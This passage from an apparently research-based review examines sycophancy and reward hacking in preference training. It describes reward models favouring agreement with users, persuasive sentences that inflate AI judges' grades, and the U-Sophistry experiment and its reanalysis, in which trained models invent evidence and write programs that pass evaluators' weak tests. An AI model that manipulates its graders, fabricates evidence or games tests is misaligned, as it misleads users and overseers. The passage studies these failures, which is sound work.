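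One weakness of the measurement is that the models were told to agree or to correct. A model told to endorse a mistake may argue for it more fully, or more awkwardly, than it would without the instruction, and either would change the gap. The selection experiment used ordinary answers, and the sign of the gap still predicted its direction, which is reassuring.

Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the right option its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest rate and the old OpenAssistant model the highest, but the Allen AI model reached 58%. Each model had scored the right answer highest before the suggestion was added, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain these failures.

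The method that reduced the penalty for hedging did not work for agreement with users' suggestions. Removing the direction associated with agreement could not lower agreement with wrong suggestions without also lowering agreement with right ones or causing other losses. A user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer, and the reward models seem to represent that evidence and the pull towards agreement in much the same way, so the pull towards agreement is harder to remove than the penalty for hedging.

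### Persuading an AI judge

An AI judge follows written instructions and can check an answer against its own knowledge. It doesn't tire, and it has no stake in the user's belief. But it reads text written by the policy, so the policy can learn to write text that influences the judge.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 AI judges on mathematics, where wording should not affect the grade. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate mistakes to problems from six benchmarks, and people checked the solutions. The judges graded each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. These sentences used seven techniques, such as telling the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before, claiming that 93% of people agreed with the solution, or mentioning the effort that had gone into it.

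The largest increase reported for a single technique was 8%, when the appeal to consistency raised the average grade GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Across the 24 pairings of four judges with six benchmarks, the appeal to effort raised the average grade in 23 and the appeal to consistency in 22, though some of these increases were very small. Some techniques also lowered grades. The claim of majority support, for example, reduced the grades GPT-4o gave on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%.

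The same four judges were lenient even without persuasion, giving wrong solutions average grades between 2.58 and 4.40 out of 5. Some of this may be fair credit for partly correct work, but the leniency was much larger than the effect of any added sentence. The researchers also compared each persuasive version only with the bare solution, not with one that had a neutral sentence added, so the extra text itself may explain part of the change.

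Combining two persuasion techniques raised grades more than using one. For one Qwen judge, combining the appeal to consistency with a reminder of the judge's commitment to logic raised grades by 6% to 11%. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse because the judge included the persuasive claims in its reasoning. Larger judges were not reliably harder to persuade. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 raised its grades more often than the 8-billion-parameter version.

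Hwang and colleagues wrote the persuasive sentences themselves, so the experiment shows a weakness but not how readily a policy would learn to exploit it during training. Small effects could still matter, because preference training depends on comparisons between answers. When the Qwen judge compared two wrong solutions to each of 100 problems, adding the appeal to consistency to one of them raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, mainly by turning ties into wins. The sample is small, so this increase is suggestive at best.

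### What the judge's instructions reward

An AI judge's instructions can favour conceding to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied judges that grade answers by a rubric, a written list of criteria. They started from 3,602 values found in real conversations with AI, such as empathy and supportiveness, and deliberately selected 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from a request that did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

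Each value had one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps under each rubric, then counted how often it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasised the opposite | 36.93% |

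The 2.95-point gap is between the two opposed rubrics. Emphasising a supportive value added only 2 points relative to the neutral judge. All 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites, with the largest gap, 6 points, for supportiveness. The gap between the opposed rubrics grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, with no sign of levelling off.

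The training algorithm, GRPO, could let a small bias in the judge accumulate. It draws a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards in a group are otherwise close together, this division can make a difference of a tenth of a point change the policy as much as a full point would in a group with more varied rewards. A judge that slightly favours validation can therefore strongly influence training on prompts where the answers are otherwise about equally good.

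The experiment does not show how much sycophancy ordinary rubrics cause. The researchers chose the values to produce the effect, and when they tried 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. They also used only one small model. The model trained by the neutral judge still agreed inappropriately 38% of the time, so most of the problem did not come from the supportive rubrics.

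### Removing the incentive or moving it

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing raters' preferences with explicit rules or AI oversight, which need not inherit raters' biases. But an explicit rule against sycophancy isn't always enough. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model, which had judged answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight.

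The researchers could see this because their reward model was built from named criteria, each with its own weight. They could then replace the bonus with a penalty. Models trained with the penalty were less likely to change their evaluation of a text based on whether the user said they liked it, although some of the effect remained. Developers cannot directly change how human raters weigh criteria. They can give raters new instructions, but they would have to pay for new judgments to find out whether the instructions had worked.

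Replacing people with AI judges therefore changes what the policy gains from. It gains from whatever the judge's instructions reward and whatever the judge fails to check, rather than from a rater's fatigue or attachment to a belief. A person would easily notice some of the resulting behaviour, such as a mathematics solution that reminds the grader of its past verdicts. Behaviour that is rated highly by both people and reward models is a harder problem. A false answer stated without hedging can gain people's trust and a higher reward-model score, so a developer who compares human judgments with those scores may find that they agree even though the answer is wrong.

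## The experiment on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, and its reanalysis

An answer that a reward model scores highly may not convince a person, so testing whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing requires training a model, showing people its answers from before and after training, and comparing their verdicts with the truth. Wen and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. After training, people approved more of the answers, although accuracy had barely changed. Other researchers later found that, on one of the two tasks, the training set-up had left the model little chance of being right. The two groups disagree about how much this matters.

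### The tasks, rewards and evaluators

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would learn to mislead people under a standard RLHF pipeline, when nothing in the prompts, data or reward was meant to elicit deception. They call this effect U-Sophistry, where sophistry is argument that sounds right but misleads and the U stands for "unintended". In earlier studies, researchers had usually produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it with deliberately exploitable rewards, which Wen and colleagues call I-Sophistry, for "intended".

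One task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and came with two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

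Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming, both with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They first trained each model to imitate human-written arguments or reference programs, then used reinforcement learning to increase one of three rewards.

The reading task used two of the rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model, trained on judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages that people had made without a time limit in an earlier study. The other came from a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena voters.

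For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed, and 0 otherwise. This proxy correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with the verdicts.

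Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge answers to reading questions and 20 to judge programs, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including readers who agreed with the model blindly. This left 35 readers, hired through Upwork and mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 programmers, who were computing or electronics students. Readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide, though reading an average passage in full would take about 15 minutes. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. No evaluator judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

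Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, the payment ranged from $1 for a wrong verdict to $9 for a correct one, both given with complete confidence. This scheme rewarded overconfidence, since a rater with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the stated confidence levels as probabilities.

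### What changed after training

The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions on each task. They approved an answer if they rated it more than 50% likely to be correct, so an "unsure" verdict counted as a rejection.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | Little | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
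| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | Little | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each reward. The increase therefore cannot be due to the trained model's errors falling on harder questions.

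On the reading task, someone guessing between the two answers would approve half of the wrong ones. The evaluators did slightly better than that before the model was trained. After training, they approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers, so the arguments led them to do worse than guessing.

The other columns show where the extra approval came from. Approval minus accuracy equals wrong approvals minus wrong rejections, and the rate of wrong verdicts is the sum of the two. After training with the general reward model, evaluators therefore wrongly approved about nine more answers in every hundred and wrongly rejected two fewer. For programming, if accuracy stayed the same, they wrongly approved about 14 more and wrongly rejected about as many as before.

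The result for the task-specific reward model is more mixed. On the same assumption, evaluators wrongly approved about eleven more answers in every hundred, but they also wrongly rejected about five more. The model's arguments became a less reliable guide to whether an answer was correct, because training made some wrong answers more convincing and some correct answers less so.

The increases were spread across most evaluators, not concentrated in a few gullible ones. After training, the error rate rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers. The evaluators also tried just as hard when judging outputs from after training. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after, while programmers spent slightly longer on programs from after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

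### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations to find out what had misled them. On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start out supporting one answer and end up supporting the other. After training, the evidence was more believable, the arguments supported one answer throughout, and the reasoning mistakes were harder to spot. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason they agreed.

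After training, wrong programs were harder to catch with evaluators' usual checks. They contained fewer obvious causes of crashes, which evaluators tended to look for first. They also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. The programs often passed the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even when they failed most of the benchmark's tests. On one problem, a wrong program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout revealed the mistake. The wrong program from after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, yet it passed every test the evaluator tried.

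Researchers at Anthropic had built a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, that almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model they had trained to write such code whenever a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues tuned a similar probe for their own model, but it did little better than chance at catching these errors. One possible reason is that their model, like the robot that only appeared to grasp objects, had learned what earned reward without any internal notion of deceiving anyone.

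To check that the flawed rewards were responsible, the researchers also trained models with a reward given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the 250 questions again. Accuracy increased, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this reward did not improve the arguments, which often left readers unsure. A developer who relied on human approval would therefore have preferred the less accurate model.

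### What the reanalysis found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), had planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

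But the trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of cases, A in some runs and B in others, so they were hardly choosing between the answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released also favored one letter, answering "B" 88.5% of the time. If the correct answers are evenly split between A and B, a model that always gives the same letter will be right about half the time. This is consistent with the original experiment, in which accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%.

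A likely cause was that the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each question could still be answered from the shortened story. It classified 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as unanswerable. Some shortening was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but the code kept only about an eighth of that.

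The reward model was given even less information, only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without any of the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check quotations or facts against the text. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples that did not include the story.

Together, these problems removed most of the reward for being right. In terms of the approval equation, the policy could do little to raise its accuracy, and the reward model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so almost all the policy could learn was a better manner of arguing. The problems also explain why the models invented so much evidence, since most of the real evidence was in a part of the story they never saw.

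The control run that rewarded true correctness suggests that the reward model's lack of access to the full stories may have mattered more than the policy's. Accuracy on the reading task rose in that run, so if it used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from the wording of the options, when the reward depended on correctness.

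The programming task had milder flaws. The code limited both the problem description and the policy's program to 384 tokens, and the first limit cut off about a third of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on program length could have favoured dense programs, which are harder to read. They did not test this, and they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming result.

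They also object that the original paper does not mention these features of the set-up, which is only partly right. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw its opening, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. The table does not mention the shortening.

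### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. To handle the longer texts, they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy would reason before choosing an answer. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model.

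| Run | Model and prompts | Story available to policy | Story available to reward model | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, original prompts | Short opening | None | About 52% → about 50% |
| Corrected | Llama 3.1, new prompts | All of it | All of it | 49% → 72% |
| Shortening restored | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Short opening | None | Ended close to 50% |

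In the corrected run, accuracy rose along with the reward, the opposite of the original result. The last two runs used the same model and prompts, so the difference of about 20 points between them is good evidence that access to the story let the policy learn to answer correctly.

The reason the original pattern disappeared is less clear. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. By that definition, they found none even after restoring the shortened stories and the blind reward model. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain why their results differ from the original ones. The new model or the new prompts must also have contributed, but they did not test the two separately. In their summary, they nevertheless attribute the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information, which their third run contradicts.

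The third run is also weak evidence that reward hacking had stopped. A policy that starts near 50% on questions with two options cannot become much less accurate unless it learns to choose wrong answers more often than right ones, so accuracy was unlikely to fall even if reward hacking continued. If the reward rose markedly while accuracy stayed near chance, the run would still count as reward hacking under Wen and colleagues' looser definition.

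The new prompts changed more than the order of reasoning and answering. They also instructed the policy to support its case with quotations, which a checker would compare with the story. They instructed the reward model not to trust quotations that failed the check, and to base its score on whether the answer and the argument were correct. Inventing evidence was one of the main ways the original model had misled people, so these instructions could have reduced the reward for misleading arguments whichever model the researchers used.

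The main limit of the reanalysis is that Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They measured accuracy and the reward model's scores, whereas the original paper's central finding was that people approved a larger share of the wrong answers after training. That share, the false positive rate, can rise in the same training run as accuracy. The corrected model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody knows whether its arguments for those answers had become more convincing.

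However, higher accuracy would have made such a change less harmful. If the false positive rate in the corrected run had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original, people would have wrongly approved about 24 of every 100 answers before training, with accuracy at 49%, and about 20 afterwards, with accuracy at 72%.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three combinations of task and reward. They argue that the task-specific reward model would have had the same problem because it never saw the story either, which is reasonable but untested. They did not run more partly because their computing budget was limited, and each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

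### The reply from Wen and colleagues

When Chandna and colleagues first posted the reanalysis in December 2025, they included a reply by the original researchers. In it, the researchers dispute whether the set-up was unrealistic and whether the resulting behaviour was intended, but not what the code did.

On realism, Wen and colleagues pointed out that popular software for reinforcement learning often shortens long texts. They agreed that the leading companies could probably afford to train on full texts but thought many others could not. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long text, and they cited earlier experiments in which human judges could not read the passages either.

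The second argument has some force, because hurried raters do approve claims they have not checked. But the comparison with earlier experiments is weak. As Chandna and colleagues note, the judges in one of those experiments had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes to search the passage, so a reward model with no access to it imitates them poorly. A reward model that saw at least part of the story, or was told which quotations were genuine, would imitate them better.

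On intent, Wen and colleagues described the experiment as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They built the flaw into the reward, but did not tell the model to deceive people, train it on examples of deception or reward deception directly. They argued that a hackable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intended, since many ordinary rewards are hackable. They also called intention a spectrum and accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

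The reply gives better support for calling the misleading behavior "unintended" than for calling the pipeline "standard". The researchers put imperfect rewards into the pipeline, and the models learned to mislead people without being instructed to. But the original paper presents the pipeline as ordinary, and its main text does not make clear that the policy saw less than a tenth of a typical story. Developers would normally treat that as a fault and fix it, because it prevents the model from learning the task.

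### What the human verdicts still show

The reanalysis does not change the evaluators' verdicts. The evaluators had the passage in front of them and earned more for being right, but they still approved many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting models. The trained models had never received feedback from these evaluators. They had learned from rewards cruder than a human reader's judgment, and what they learned also persuaded human readers.

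The programming result is the stronger of the two. Its reward came from running the program rather than from a reward model that lacked the relevant text, and most of the problem descriptions were complete. Its main weakness is that the reward relied on only two tests, chosen for being easy. Developers who train models on code normally use more.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary preference training has this effect. Developers would want to know what a model learns when it can earn reward either by being right or by sounding right, but on the reading task the model could mostly earn it only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that products trained on users' own ratings have misled people as a result. They doubt that the experiment shows how strongly this incentive affects models when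 paid annotators give the feedback.

The evaluators also did not state a view before reading the model's argument, and the prompts contained no opinion that the model could have adopted. The experiment therefore measures persuasion in a setting where the model had no opposing view to concede to. Wen and colleagues did not include a group who answered the reading questions from the passage alone, whereas some quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues answered without a partner. A reader who approved a wrong answer may have given up a correct first impression, or may not have formed one at all. The results show that training made wrong answers easier to accept, but not that it made the model better at changing the mind of someone who already disagreed.

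### Later experiments with AI judges and weak tests

No published study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the full stories. The closest later experiments use AI judges instead of people. They are cheaper to run and easier to control, but they can show only that wrong answers became more convincing to a model.

The nearest parallel is Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), in which a 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The share of wrong answers accepted by judges from other developers also rose, from 48% to 57% for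 a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model.

This result bears directly on the dispute because a school mathematics problem gives the judge all the information needed to check the answer, so a missing text cannot have caused the rise. As a control, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the known solution. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points, and the judge's acceptance rate did not become any more inflated. Wen and colleagues' control had produced a similar result.

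But Zhou had also used an answer format that suppressed the policy's reasoning, which made it hard for the policy to be right. When the policy could reason step by step, it started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. On questions about common misconceptions, which the policy already answered truthfully 89% of the time, the judge did not overestimate accuracy. So a policy can learn to write more convincing errors even when the judge has full information, but the effect is largest when the policy is usually wrong. This agrees with both the original result and the corrected run.

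*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) describes similar runs with even smaller policies. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose by about 5 points when the reward depended on the true answer, but showed no detectable gain when the reward came from an AI judge. Late in training, the strongest judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the weaker ones accepted 76% to 99%. The strongest judge accepted one fluent answer that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

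The evidence on weak tests for programs points the other way. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks with two versions of the reward. One used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 tests per task. The smaller set often rewarded wrong programs, and Zhang's audit confirmed bugs in nearly half of the 2,821 suspect programs.

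The policy did not learn to exploit this weakness. The share of wrong programs that earned reward was as high in the first training steps as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Both versions improved and finished within a quarter of a point of each other on new tasks. Two other model families gave similar results, and in one of them the share of wrong programs that earned reward fell. Weak tests therefore do not always produce a model that specialises in passing them.

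Several differences could explain why Zhang's result doesn't match Wen and colleagues' programming result. Wen and colleagues used a larger model and harder problems, and they picked the two easiest tests, whereas Zhang used the tests that came with each task. Zhang also measured only whether the programs worked, so the experiment would not have detected a policy whose programs were wrong no more often than before but were harder for a person to find fault with.

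*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which studies looser kinds of dishonesty, reports that RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators gave a perfect rating to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. On political questions, vague qualifiers rose by about 10%, empty rhetoric by about 6%, and unverified claims and true but misleading statements by about 4% each. Ratings and misleading language rose together, as we would expect from Wen and colleagues' account. But these figures describe the text, so this study also leaves open whether readers came to believe anything false.

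## Disagreements that run over several turns

In most of the experiments so far, the model gives one answer and a rater judges it. In a longer conversation, the user can object and the model can reply, so the rater's opinion may change before they give a rating. Whether training then favours persuasion or concession depends on when the rater judges and on how the training method divides credit among the model's replies.

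### One choice per turn or one verdict per conversation

The crowdworkers who built the HH-RLHF dataset for Bai and colleagues chose between two replies at every turn. Each choice is an ordinary comparison with the conversation so far as the prompt, so a reward model can learn from it in the usual way. Credit is easy to assign because each choice concerns a single reply. But the conversation continues only from the chosen reply, so the rater never finds out how it would have gone after the rejected one.

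*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what raters can miss when they compare single replies. If a user's question is too vague to answer well, asking for more detail may be the best reply, but a rater who compares it with a direct answer can't know that without seeing the rest of the conversation. The paper's method therefore uses one preference between two complete conversations that begin with the same prompt.

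The training method then has to work out which replies earned the verdict. The crudest solution is to give every reply in the conversation the same final reward. A better one trains a second model to estimate, at each point, how the verdict is likely to turn out if the policy carries on as it usually does. The credit for a reply is then

credit = expected verdict after the reply − expected verdict before it

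which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. A reply earns positive credit if it improves the expected ending, even if it looked poor at the time.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues tested this with a teacher model that explained topics to a student model, using Google's Gemini Ultra as the rater. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, Gemini preferred, 82% of the time, the conversations of a model trained by RLHF on whole-conversation verdicts to those of a model trained on turn-by-turn choices. With a smaller teacher, it did so only 55% of the time. These results give developers some reason to prefer whole-conversation verdicts, though *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that collecting paired preferences over long conversations is often impractical.

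### A wrong answer, an objection and two ways to continue

In this version of the church window example, the user is right. The user asks why the panes are thicker at the bottom, and the model replies that glass flows. The user objects that glaziers made the panes uneven. In its second reply, the model either concedes or defends its claim with an invented measurement. In its third, it says more about how glaziers worked if it conceded, or cites another invented source if it argued.

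With made-up but plausible numbers, the two kinds of label point in opposite directions:

| Second reply | Raters who prefer it at that turn | Raters who approve of the finished conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes | 60% | 60% |
| Argues | 40% | 70% |

At the second turn, the argument convinces 40% of raters and the rest prefer the concession, so the log-odds favour conceding by 0.41. By the end of the arguing conversation, half of the holdouts are also convinced, so 70% of raters believe that glass flows and approve of the model. In the conceding conversation, 40% of raters mark the model down because its first answer was wrong, which leaves 60% who approve. Ratings of the whole conversation therefore favour arguing by 10 points, even though arguing talks most raters out of a true belief.

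If the policy argues half the time after a wrong first answer, expected approval before its second reply is 65%, so the credit formula gives arguing +5 points and conceding −5. Suppose also that the policy's first answer is correct half the time, and that conversations with a correct first answer end in 90% approval. Expected approval at the start is then 77.5%, and the wrong first answer gets −12.5 points. Training therefore discourages the original error but encourages the policy to defend it.

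As the policy learns to argue every time, approval after a wrong first answer rises to 70%, and the penalty for that answer shrinks to 10 points. Cruder credit assignment, in which every reply shares the final reward, is worse because rewarding a successful argument also reinforces the mistake it defended. Precise credit assignment identifies the reply that won the rater over, but it doesn't check whether the rater's verdict was correct.

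A choice at each turn offers only partial protection, since the rater makes it after reading the argument. But if the model is right and the user is wrong, the same 40% and 70% describe people gradually giving up a false belief. Turn-by-turn choices would then teach the model to drop a correct answer at the first objection, while the final verdict would reward it for patiently explaining. The final verdict mostly measures whether the model and the rater end in agreement, regardless of which one changed position.

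### Whether published methods check the truth

Gemini's instructions in the teaching experiment show how easily a label can fail to reflect truth. They describe a good lesson by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clear and enthusiastic explanation and room for questions. They don't require what the teacher said to be correct, so a teacher that confidently taught a contented student the myth that glass flows could score well.

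In a second experiment by Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, the policy played a car dealer and its reward was the sale price, whether or not it described the car accurately. They use selling to explain why feedback on whole conversations helps, because a high opening price may look like a mistake at the time but raise the final price.

Methods for other kinds of dialogue also mostly reward the quality a listener would perceive. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) builds preference pairs at each turn from scores for meaning, sound and style. The reward model in the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares each reply with a reference reply to the same conversation, sometimes using a rubric, so it checks facts only to the extent that the reference or rubric covers them. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual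 Users in Dialogues* (2025) adds up scores from every turn and compares the model's output with a known truth, but that truth is the user's preferences.

Researchers who train tool-using agents can do better because they often have the right answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) credits each intermediate turn with how much it changes the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer. In the church windows example, a rule like this would reward the model for accepting the user's correction and give it nothing for a convincing defence of flowing glass. But the rule needs a known answer for every training conversation, and requests for advice or opinion rarely have one.

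### How models respond to pushback

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London released *Can we trust AI on climate information?* at the COP31 climate conference. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers. Das (2026) reported in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

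Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten changed at the first sign of disagreement. If the fall in accuracy comes entirely from these changed answers, plain disagreement accounts for roughly 25 to 28 points of it, and the claimed credentials and false evidence account for the rest. Accounts of the worst cases differ. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model eventually confirmed false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, while Global Issues reports this of only some models.

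An overall rate of yielding can hide large differences in what makes models yield. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations about 760,000 times with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one part of the study, the models judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. The researchers then added one line from the user and asked for the verdict again. Because models sometimes change their answers when nobody has objected, the researchers also repeated each conversation without the line and subtracted the changes that occurred. The table shows the increase in changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of the models.

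| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User doubts the answer without giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Across the models, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so how far a model yields to an opinion barely predicts how far it yields to doubt. Claude Opus 5 changed little under either. A developer who trained a model to resist "Are you sure?" could easily leave it vulnerable to "I think it was wrong", or the reverse.

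Pushback also had much more effect on close calls. An opposing opinion changed about 40 percentage points more verdicts when a model's own repeated answers had been split than when they had all agreed. Yielding on a close moral question is often reasonable, and these stories had no official right answer. But Claude Sonnet 5 also changed 17.5 percentage points more of the verdicts on which its 21 earlier answers had been unanimous.

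In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three small open models gave up more correct answers to multiple-choice questions when the user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. Objections with no content overturned 38.6% of answers for a Llama model, but only 10.7% for a Mistral model and 0.8% for a Gemma model. The effect of repetition fits the climate result if models make most of their concessions early and some further ones under repeated pressure.

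### When the tendency to yield appears

*Don't Blame The Preferences* found that models give in to disagreement even before preference training begins. The study followed three open models through their training. At each stage, the researchers asked mathematical and medical questions, then answered the models' replies with four increasingly forceful rebuttals: simple disagreement, a claim of authority, an argument and a citation. They measured how often the models abandoned correct answers for wrong ones.

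| Model | Trained on raw text only | After imitating good answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training lowered the rate for two of the models and raised it by 3.3 points for the third, OLMo. OLMo's rate rose another 4.1 points in the next stage, which used automatically checkable rewards with no raters involved. Across this benchmark and two others, on opinions and personal advice, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

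These results count against the idea that raters taught the models to give in. They don't show that raters' preferences are harmless, since a training stage that rewarded correctness could have reduced the problem more. The models are also small, and commercial developers use more data, and different data. The results for the raw-text models need particular caution, because these models often continued the text with new questions and the researchers had to filter out those replies.

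*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval, the benchmark behind the table, changes the timing and strength of its rebuttals together and never varies other factors, such as the number of turns or whether the user names an alternative answer. Because the benchmark was the same for every stage, the comparison between stages is more reliable than the absolute rates.

### Models that wrongly hold firm

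The climate researchers challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its mind would have had a perfect score on that test. Such a model would also be impossible to correct. Measuring the two faults separately takes two rates: the share s of right answers that the model abandons under pushback, and the share c of wrong answers that it corrects. If it starts with accuracy a, then

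accuracy after pushback = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports how a Qwen and a Llama model responded when users pushed back on their answers. The models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers. When they were wrong, the same kind of pushback led them to the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At these rates, such pushback lowers accuracy unless the model was initially right less than about a quarter of the time. The models were therefore both too quick to yield and too hard to correct, though part of the low correction rate may reflect questions they could not answer at all.

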